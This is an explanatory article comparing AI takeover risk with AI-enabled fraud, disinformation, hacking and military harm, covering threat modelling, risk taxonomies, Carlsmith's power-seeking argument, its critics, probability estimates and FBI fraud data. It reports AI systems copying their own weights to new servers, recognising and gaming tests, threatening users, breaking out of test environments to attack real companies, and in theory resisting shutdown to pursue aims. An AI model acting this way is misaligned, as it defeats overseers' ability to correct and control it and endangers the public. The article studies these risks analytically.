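# AI takeover risk compared with AI-enabled fraud, disinformation, hacking and military harm

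## What a threat model is and how AI risks are classified

Some researchers and developers warn that future artificial intelligence (AI) systems could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Other warnings concern harm that people do with AI: criminals fake voices and faces to steal money, propagandists mass-produce disinformation, hackers break into computers faster, and armies use AI to find targets. All of these are called "AI risk", often in the same speech or bill. But warnings about takeover and warnings about fraud rest on different claims about who does the harm, how it happens and what could stop it, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for the other.

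*How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026), an article in Singapore's Straits Times, does not clearly separate AI escaping human control from people misusing AI. The headline suggests that AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, have escaped their owners' control. The text lists four "existential threats": bioterrorism, cyberattacks, mass disinformation and advanced weapons. In most of Lee's examples, though, people are in charge. Researchers asked Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic, for help in making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. An attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government agencies and compromised about 400 million records. Developers based in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of kamikaze drones. In the Mexican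 case, the models did much of the work, including working out the steps, but the attacker gave them the tasks.

Three days later, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) described AI bots that design an unstoppable disease, unleash a nuclear war, or turn the Earth into paper clip factories (a well-known thought experiment about a machine that pursues a trivial goal without limit). Both articles include a deadly germ, but Lee worries about a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot, while in the doomsday scenario an AI system designs the germ on its own initiative. Keeping dangerous people away from chatbots would help against the terrorist but not against the AI system.

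### Threat modelling

Computer security uses threat modelling to keep such cases apart. *Your Security Plan*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, defines a threat as any possible event that would defeat a person's attempts to protect their data, and threat modelling as working out what to protect and from whom. The practice has roots in the 1990s. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg described a scheme called STRIDE in an internal Microsoft journal in April 1999, in a paper that the security consultant Adam Shostack calls revolutionary in *20 Years of STRIDE*. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of attack, including spoofing (posing as someone else) and denial of service (overloading a system until it stops). Microsoft adopted it in 2002, according to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework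 for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) reduced the practice to four questions for a team: what it is building, what could go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did the job well.

Aragon's *Threat Modeling* applies the same thinking to a house. The owner asks what is worth protecting (jewellery, electronics, documents, photos), who might take it, how likely that is, how bad the loss would be, and how much trouble prevention is worth. If the most likely threat is a burglar at the back door, a better lock makes sense, but it would not protect the documents from a burst pipe.

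Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers the term "risk pathway modeling" because "threat modeling" implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. That is a fair point about the term's origins, but many people who work on AI now use it more broadly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with guidance from over 100 experts, describes threat modelling as a structured process for mapping how AI-related risks may come about. In this broader sense, a threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, against whom, and what could stop it. This definition suits AI because it covers both deliberate attacks and harms that nobody intended. It also covers the disputed case of AI takeover, in which the AI system itself would be the threat actor.

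### The main terms, with a case for each

"Existential" and "catastrophic" describe how bad a harm is, and both journalists and researchers use them loosely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought "existential risk" into academic use in 2002, defined it as a risk that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord's later definition, which Chin adopts, is "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential." Under both definitions, the harm must be permanent but need not include extinction, so a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove would qualify, even with billions of people alive under it.

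A catastrophe, by contrast, is a very large harm from which humanity could recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts the threshold at roughly 10 per cent of the world's population. Its historical examples are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. The threshold counts everyone affected, not only the dead; the deaths in the 1918 pandemic amounted to less than a tenth of the people then living. Chin sets a lower bar of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. Ten per cent of today's population is about 800 million people, roughly a hundred times Chin's figure. Laws set other thresholds, so a claim that AI poses "catastrophic risk" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the scale of harm.

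The remaining terms describe how a harm comes about. Misuse is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause. The attack on the Mexican agencies is a clear example. It illustrates Grey and Segerie's point that misuse can occur even when the AI works exactly as its designers intended.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues cite an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". No one had asked for the threats or profited from them. No one had lost control of the chatbot either, since the developer could still change or withdraw it.

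Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It ranges from brief and local to permanent and global. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for the extreme end, where regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible, but their evidence includes small-scale laboratory versions of steps towards it. In one study, a model had the chance to copy what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and it copied them to new servers. Outside a laboratory, such a copy might keep running after the developer had shut down the original.

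AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will, has been described only in scenarios. Takeover is narrower than loss of control, which also includes what Bengio and colleagues call "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer exercise control, though no system worked to displace them. Takeover is also narrower than existential risk, because the unremovable regime in the example above could have human rulers who use AI to stay in power.

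Knowing that an AI model hacked a server is not enough to classify the risk, because the classification depends on why the model did it. In late September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion piece, treated the news as a reason for the United States and China to agree on guard rails, but which guard rails are needed depends on the cause. If somebody told the model to break in, the intrusion was misuse. If the model broke in as a shortcut to some innocent task, it was misalignment, and also a loss of control for as long as nobody could stop it.

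Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises from competition and incentives among many actors, without a single culprit or fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, illustrate it with the outbreak of the First World War. On one well-known reading, Europe's railways helped to cause the war. Their interlocking schedules meant that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so governments that mainly feared attack had little room to wait. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if they did contribute to the war, they did so without malfunctioning or being misused.

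### Three ways of sorting the risks

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the then-common habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories focus on the last link in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. They added structure as a third perspective. The three differ in what would have to change to reduce the danger. For misuse, a malicious person's motives or access would have to change, and for accidents, an engineer's competence or caution. Structural risk would stay about the same if any one person were replaced.

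A fatal crash in 2018 shows how incentives can contribute to AI accidents. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped somewhat, but they would have faced the same incentives.

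AI can also put pressure on the world around it. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. If AI helped one state track another's submarines and missiles, the second state might feel compelled to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this scenario illustrative and take no position on whether it is plausible.

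The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, groups risks into three categories by their source. Malicious use covers criminal content such as scams, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks, which result from the widespread use of capable AI across society, cover effects on the labour market and human autonomy. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) Unlike the previous edition, the 2026 report leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability. It also has no section on military use and does not treat battlefield targeting as a risk in its own right.

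Takeover fits awkwardly in the "malfunctions" group. An AI system that invents a legal citation and one that outwits its overseers both do something their makers did not want, but the first error comes from too little ability and the second requires a great deal of it. Chin separates the two by asking whether a model fails at something people want or succeeds at something they do not want. Making systems more competent fixes the first problem but could make the second worse.

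The broadest of the classifications is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them both by cause and by the kind of hazard or harm. The causal scheme records whether a human or an AI system brings the harm about, whether it does so on purpose, and whether this happens before or after deployment. The second scheme has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists disinformation and fraud as separate subdomains, groups cyberattacks with weapons and mass harm, and puts "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" in a different domain from all of these.

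| Classification | Sorts by | AI takeover | Fraud and disinformation | Hacking | Military harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | What would have to change to reduce the risk | Accident, possibly with structural causes | Misuse | Misuse, or structure where rivals feel they must strike first | Any of the three, depending on the case |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malice, failure or widespread use | Malfunctions | Malicious use | Malicious use | No section |
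| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Kind of hazard or harm | AI pursuing its own goals | Two subdomains under malicious actors | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Same subdomain as hacking |

The repository records which risks the writers of risk frameworks choose to list, not how likely or how bad those risks are, because Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) coded each risk as its original source had presented it. In an earlier version with 1,612 risks, *The AI Risk Repository* attributed 41 per cent to AI systems and 39 per cent to humans, and found intentional and unintentional harms about equally common. AI pursuing its own goals made up 7 per cent of entries, fraud 5 per cent, and competitive dynamics, the category closest to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural pressure, only 1 per cent. The average framework mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains and none mentioned all of them, so people who start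 from different frameworks can easily misunderstand each other.

The categories in all of these schemes overlap. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of human control as a malfunction, but note that a person could deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine that control. Grey and Segerie divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and expect most real cases to mix the three. For instance, an attacker who corrupts a model's training may produce a misaligned model. Some critics argue against separating misuse from misalignment at all. But a classification can still be useful when its categories overlap considerably, as long as the pure cases call for different responses, as they seem to here.

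### Five questions

Knowing a risk's category still leaves most of a threat model blank. The MIT causal scheme, for instance, records who acts and whether they mean to, but not what holds the harm in check or who could step in. Five questions fill in the rest:

1. Who acts, and with what aim? A fraudster wants money and an army wants to win, and both can respond to punishment or retaliation. A misaligned AI system would be pursuing an aim that nobody chose, and no court can threaten it with prison. In a structural risk many actors each pursue ordinary aims, and the harm is nobody's aim.

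2. What does AI add? Fraud, propaganda, hacking and war are all much older than AI, so the relevant quantity is what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk: the extra danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For takeover the question changes its meaning, because without AI there is no takeover to compare with.

3. What limits the harm? Lee cites a 2025 finding by the research organisation RAND that turning a chatbot's knowledge into a working biological weapon would still take specialised expertise and physical laboratory work. Limits like these hold back a human attacker whether or not the attacker knows about them. Against a capable AI system with aims of its own, one has to ask as well whether the system could plan around them.

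4. Are failures visible and correctable? After the Uber crash, investigators could establish what had happened, and other companies could learn from it. Grey and Segerie note that an existential catastrophe rules this out by definition, since nobody would be left in a position to apply the lesson. Visibility can fail earlier. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

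5. Who can prevent it? A bank can delay a suspicious transfer, a software company can repair a flaw, and a government can restrict what its own army deploys. Only a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, can change how such a model behaves before anyone else has it. And where rivals drive each other to take risks, as with the railways of 1914, no single one of them can remove the danger by acting alone.

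## The argument that AI could take over

No AI system has ever seized power over a country, so the case for takeover risk rests on an argument about systems that companies may build in future. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the most explicit version. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true.

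| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they will not seek power against their designers' intentions than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
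| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

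### From useful planners to power-seekers

The systems Carlsmith has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they know enough about the world to work out what would happen if they had more computing power or if people tried to turn them off. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans its moves but lacks this wider knowledge because it models only the board. Carlsmith counts a system as having objectives if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it plans towards something, however it works internally.

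This is a lower bar than some others set. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries about what he calls "powerful AI". *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. In January 2026 he thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on such broad ability or on a sudden leap in progress, and the power-seeking could come from many systems at once.

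Developers would build such systems mainly because planning is useful. Running a business or a series of experiments requires choosing actions for their consequences, and customers will pay for software that can do this. The ability to plan might also appear as a by-product when developers train a model for something else. Carlsmith's main doubt was that narrow, specialised programs might handle most tasks instead. That doubt is weaker now than it was in 2021, because AI companies have since made agents a central product.

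The third premise, about aims, is harder to judge. Developers shape a modern model's objectives indirectly, by choosing a measure of good performance and training the model until it scores well. The measure may only roughly match what the developers want, and several objectives could earn the same score. The resulting misbehaviour can be highly competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. He still gave this premise only a 40 per cent probability, because a system has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one, and developers can restrict its abilities, monitor it and test it before release.

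Most unintended aims would not threaten humanity. An AI system running an electrical grid for two towns might, because of a flaw in its objectives, supply only one of them during storms. People might suffer badly, but engineers could switch the system off. The danger would be much greater if the system broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or blocked the engineers who tried to remove it. Carlsmith expects capable planners with flawed aims to tend towards such behaviour because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any aim, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The system would resist being switched off or retrained because its present aim would then go unfulfilled, even if it hated no one and did not value power for its own sake.

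AI players in a game have shown a rudimentary form of seeking control over resources as a means to another goal. OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to use the objects, and the hiders learned to lock a ramp away before the seekers could reach it. But the world was very simple, and nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

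Many intelligent people show little interest in power, which seems to be evidence against instrumental convergence. Carlsmith answers that few people spend their lives trying to found a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power people seek depends partly on how easily they can get it, and a very capable AI system might get it easily. But people also have scruples, and many would leave the cheque alone if they knew it belonged to someone else. Training might give AI systems something similar. Carlsmith accepts that developers will select strongly against any power-seeking they can see, and that this might produce systems that never consider such plans. But he suspects it would be difficult to make a good planner consistently overlook one kind of plan that works.

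Some researchers have tried to support instrumental convergence mathematically by treating power as the number of options open to an agent. The more options an agent has, the more likely one of them is to serve its aims. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* criticises the use of such results as grounds for expecting a catastrophe. Even a sound theorem about most possible aims would not show which aims training produces. Carlsmith himself treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could prove false.

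### An opponent that plans, and a failure nobody can undo

One feature that sets this threat apart from ordinary technological accidents is that the source of the harm can plan against the people trying to prevent it. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread. A power-seeking AI system would work against efforts to stop it, possibly with more skill than the people making them, and could start before its release. For example, it would have a reason to pass a safety test if passing served its aims, regardless of how it would behave afterwards.

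Even very simple software can end up gaming a test. Carlsmith recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from replicating too fast by measuring each new mutant in an isolated test environment and deleting the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to pass it some of the time. They did this through blind selection, without understanding anything. A system that understood a test's purpose could presumably do better. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists among the preconditions for catastrophe that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

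A complete failure may also leave nobody able to learn from it. Engineers made bridges and aircraft safe partly by studying the ones that failed. Carlsmith thinks an engineered virus is a better comparison for power-seeking AI, since a single escape could spread too far for anyone to contain. A laboratory that stored a virus able to kill nearly everyone would need far higher safety standards than any bridge, and would need them from the first day.

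People could still learn a lot from smaller failures. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", in which AI systems steal money or seize infrastructure but people stop them. Recalls, new laws and even international bans might follow, much as nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States. But he sees several ways this learning could fail. Fast progress might leave little time to react. Safer systems might cost more or perform worse, which would put cautious companies at a disadvantage. And a system with long-term aims might behave well for years after release, until people could no longer stop it.

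Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that some official definitions of loss of control require that there be no clear path back to control, while others do not. They propose three degrees, ranked by how bad an event is and how hard it is to stop: "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily; "bounded" loss of control, which they can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and includes human extinction. Their analysis leaves out human disempowerment, the central outcome in Carlsmith's argument, because it is so uncertain.

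Serious damage also falls far short of permanent disempowerment. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, so the $1 trillion in the fourth premise is roughly six Katrinas. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion, and American institutions survived the pandemic. His 40 per cent for the fifth premise reflects both this gap and his view that a world with that much damage from power-seeking AI would already be in dire trouble. He gives the last premise 95 per cent rather than 100 because a future under AI control might conceivably turn out well.

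### How far to trust the 5 per cent

Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His low and high guesses for each premise give totals of about 1 per cent and about 40 per cent. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, modest changes to each have a large effect on the total. Lowering all six by ten percentage points gives 1.6 per cent, and raising them by ten points, with the last capped at 100 per cent, gives about 13 per cent.

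Several critics think the method makes the total probability too low. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. They may also judge later premises without fully assuming that the earlier ones have come true. For example, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, that would suggest people were bad at controlling them. Carlsmith raises both problems himself. He also notes that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and would add a percentage point or two to account for this.

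*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* goes further and objects that Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for humanity to meet with catastrophe, rather than what humanity would have to achieve to make catastrophe extremely unlikely. If several things must go right to achieve that, a failure in any one of them could be enough for catastrophe, so the risk looks higher. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the online post in which Carlsmith shared the text, wrote that a 5 per cent risk means 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to the commenter "an awful lot of confidence".

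There are also reasons to suspect the opposite error. Carlsmith admits that his scenario feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. As a check, he tried a version with only three premises and again got about 5 per cent, but by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

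The breakdown is more useful than the total because readers who disagree with a number can change it and recalculate. For instance, a reader who thinks the first two premises are now almost certain, and keeps the other numbers, gets about 10 per cent. The risk then depends on whether developers can give AI systems safe aims and whether people can stop the ones that go wrong.

### Physical limits and human control

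In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence possible but extremely unlikely. They reject the common analogy with humans, who have wiped out less intelligent species. They point out that in the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. One species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and they argue that none of these applies to current AI.

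Richards and colleagues mainly argue that AI depends on people. People mine the metals, run the power stations, make the chips and lay the cables, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep them alive. It could do without human labour only if the whole chain of production were automated. They expect that to take a long time, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they see each major step towards it as a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

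This is a good argument against sudden extinction, but a weaker one against takeover. A system that needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to leave them in charge. It might get its way by deceiving people, paying them or making them depend on it. Richards and colleagues anticipate this, and recommend training and software like those already used against phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). These should help against familiar tricks, but it is less clear that they would work against a system more persuasive than any human. The checkpoints have a similar weakness. Automating a mine or a chip factory looks like ordinary progress, and an AI system that was waiting to take over would give nobody a reason to stop.

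Richards and colleagues also compare concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is to exist. An infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero, so it ends all debate about priorities. The objection works against anyone who reasons this way, but Carlsmith argues instead that the probability is substantial. Someone who accepts a figure like 5 per cent does not need to assume an infinite loss to take the risk seriously. The objection would be much stronger if the true figure were one in a million.

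Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, focus on institutions more than physical limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They think people can also keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. In slides on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the products companies build with it and from its gradual adoption, and stresses the "big gap between models and products". On this view, an AI system has only as much power as organisations give it, and organisations have good commercial reasons to avoid systems they cannot control.

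The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But the blogger also says that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies. Carlsmith's argument suggests another reply. Commercial pressure weeds out systems that misbehave openly, but he worries most about systems that behave well enough to be worth using. Slow adoption also offers little protection if a model acts before release, while its developer is still testing it.

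### What tests in 2026 showed

In 2026, models under internal testing at both Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Samuel Marks, who leads a model oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that models from several developers had broken out of secure test environments and into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this". Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause training while they investigated.

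These incidents support the claim that capable agents sometimes gain access nobody meant them to have. They are much weaker evidence that such agents have lasting aims, since a model may break a rule simply to finish its task. The outcome fits Carlsmith's hopeful scenario, in which people notice a failure and respond. But Marks also warned that nobody can yet align such systems reliably, and that existing methods only "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

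According to Nolan, executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because stronger models usually seem to follow users' intentions more closely. But a stronger model can do more harm when it departs from those intentions, so fewer failures would not necessarily mean less risk.

### Estimates of the probability

Published estimates differ more than twentyfold, partly because people are estimating different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for both people weaponising AI and AI systems escaping control. Some of the figures below are for takeover, some are for extinction, and one is for any AI-caused disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

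| Who, and when | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2022 survey | AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome | 5% |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | More than 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction or cuts the population below 5,000 by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 0.38% |
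| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |

The survey of researchers by the research group AI Impacts shows how much the wording matters. The typical answer rose to 10 per cent when the question specified that humans had lost control of advanced AI, although this is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be likelier than all of them together. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the question in a later round, in which half the respondents again gave 5 per cent or more. The survey's leader says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings.

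The tournament was more careful. As Rose Hadshar describes, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people exchange arguments and revise their forecasts over several months in 2022, with incentives for accuracy and good explanations. They included superforecasters, who have a strong record on shorter-term questions about politics and economics. The sceptics argued that killing everyone would be hard because millions of people live in very remote places and humans would defend themselves. More worried participants replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once. In a follow-up survey, participants considered a future in which AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 in that scenario at 1 per cent and AI experts put it at 6 per cent, so the two groups disagree about more than how soon such AI will arrive.

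Experts have so far been more accurate than superforecasters about the pace of AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of the questions with known answers, found that the people who did best on short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risk than the others, so short-term accuracy does not show whose estimate of extinction risk is closer to the truth.

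The 2026 panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). They cover any catastrophe on that scale that AI directly causes, whether or not an AI system ends up in power. The experts' estimate was five times as high for a world with rapid progress, mainly because people would have less time to adapt.

Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where he works on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. He gave his estimate as a personal view when he publicly backed Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He worried that the technology might soon develop and improve itself, but he called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher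 puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026).

Others who know the technology well have given similar figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. In Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) he calls 10 per cent "a not unreasonable estimate". Amodei's 25 per cent is for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides takeover. These are informed opinions, but there are no past AI takeovers to check them against.

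### The five questions

In a takeover, the AI system itself acts, and its aim could be as ordinary as finishing a task. It might still respond to incentives. Carlsmith points out that people can safely hire a contractor who cares only about money, provided they keep him away from the company bank account and would catch him if he stole. The same approach could work with AI systems, but these precautions become less effective as a system gets better at hacking and covering its tracks.

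In a takeover, the AI itself would be the adversary, with advantages that no human conspirator has. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and millions of copies could cooperate on a single task.

For now, the harm AI systems can do is limited because they need human labour, hardware that people can disconnect, and permission to act. These limits weaken as companies automate more of the economy and hand over more decisions to AI, which each company may have good reasons to do.

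The break-outs of 2026 were visible and correctable, at least in the cases that came to light. But if a system hid its aims until it could no longer be stopped, people would not see the failure in time to correct it. A long run without incidents would therefore not distinguish safe AI systems from ones that were waiting to act.

Frontier developers have the most influence over preventing an AI takeover, but organisations that use AI can help too. Stix and colleagues advise these organisations to consider where they deploy an AI system, what it can access from there and what they authorise it to do, and to limit its permissions to the minimum the task requires. A developer that slows down alone may fall behind, however. Marks says that companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and partly because they fear less responsible competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,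 has called for voluntary steps to slow down and for binding rules that might hold every company to a more measured pace.

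## Fraud and disinformation

An AI takeover would require a system with its own aims, whereas fraud and disinformation require only a person who wants money or influence. AI makes it easier for that person to produce convincing text, audio or video and tailor it to its recipient. The message must still reach someone who believes it and acts on it, perhaps by sending money or voting differently.

A fraudster can make a living by deceiving one target in a thousand, but changing an election result usually requires influencing many thousands of people while opponents try to counter that influence. This difference helps explain why the police can already count victims of AI-enabled fraud, while researchers struggle to find any effect of AI on elections.

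### What cheaper messages change

In an invented example, a gang sends 10,000 messages, each tailored to what the recipient has posted online. One recipient in 1,000 pays, losing $1,500 on average. Each message costs the gang $2 if a person writes it and 5 cents if AI does.

| | Human writers | AI, same number of messages | AI, ten times as many | AI, ten times as many, warier public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
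| Messages sent | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who pay | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Victims' losses | $15,000 | $15,000 | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of messages | $20,000 | $500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Gang's profit | −$5,000 | $14,500 | $145,000 | $25,000 |

The scam loses money with human writers, but AI makes it profitable. The messages are no more convincing, and each batch of 10,000 does the same damage as before. The extra harm comes from gangs running scams that were not worth running until now and sending more messages. To break even, the gang needs one recipient in 750 to pay if people write the messages, but only one in 30,000 if AI does. The gang in the last column therefore stays in business even though a warier public has cut its takings by four fifths.

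AI saves much less on crude bulk email, which already costs almost nothing to send. It may also save little where criminals don't pay their workers. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the gangs behind most cryptocurrency investment scams operate from Southeast Asia and use trafficked people as forced labour. Even if AI writes the messages, gangs still have to collect the money and hide where it went.

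### What victims lose

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. The 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or about 4 per cent, of the losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
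| Investment scams | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Technical support scams | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Posing as the government | $798 million | $7 million | 1% |
| All types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4% |

Investment scams account for 71 per cent of the AI-linked losses. Criminals use chatbots to hold thousands of different conversations at once, and they use fake videos in which celebrities or chief executives recommend the investment. Victims reported only about $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payment.

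The 4 per cent figure does not show how much of the fraud AI caused. It probably understates how often criminals use AI, because victims who don't suspect AI won't mention it, and the FBI says many do not realise it may be involved. But some of the people who did mention AI might have lost the same money to a scammer who didn't use it. The FBI also has no earlier AI count for comparison, so the figure cannot yet show a trend.

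The Consumer Federation of America tried to account for unreported crimes in its estimate of 2025 losses, which beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises. It estimated total losses of $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. Because the estimate builds on the FBI's data, it is not an independent check on the share of losses involving AI.

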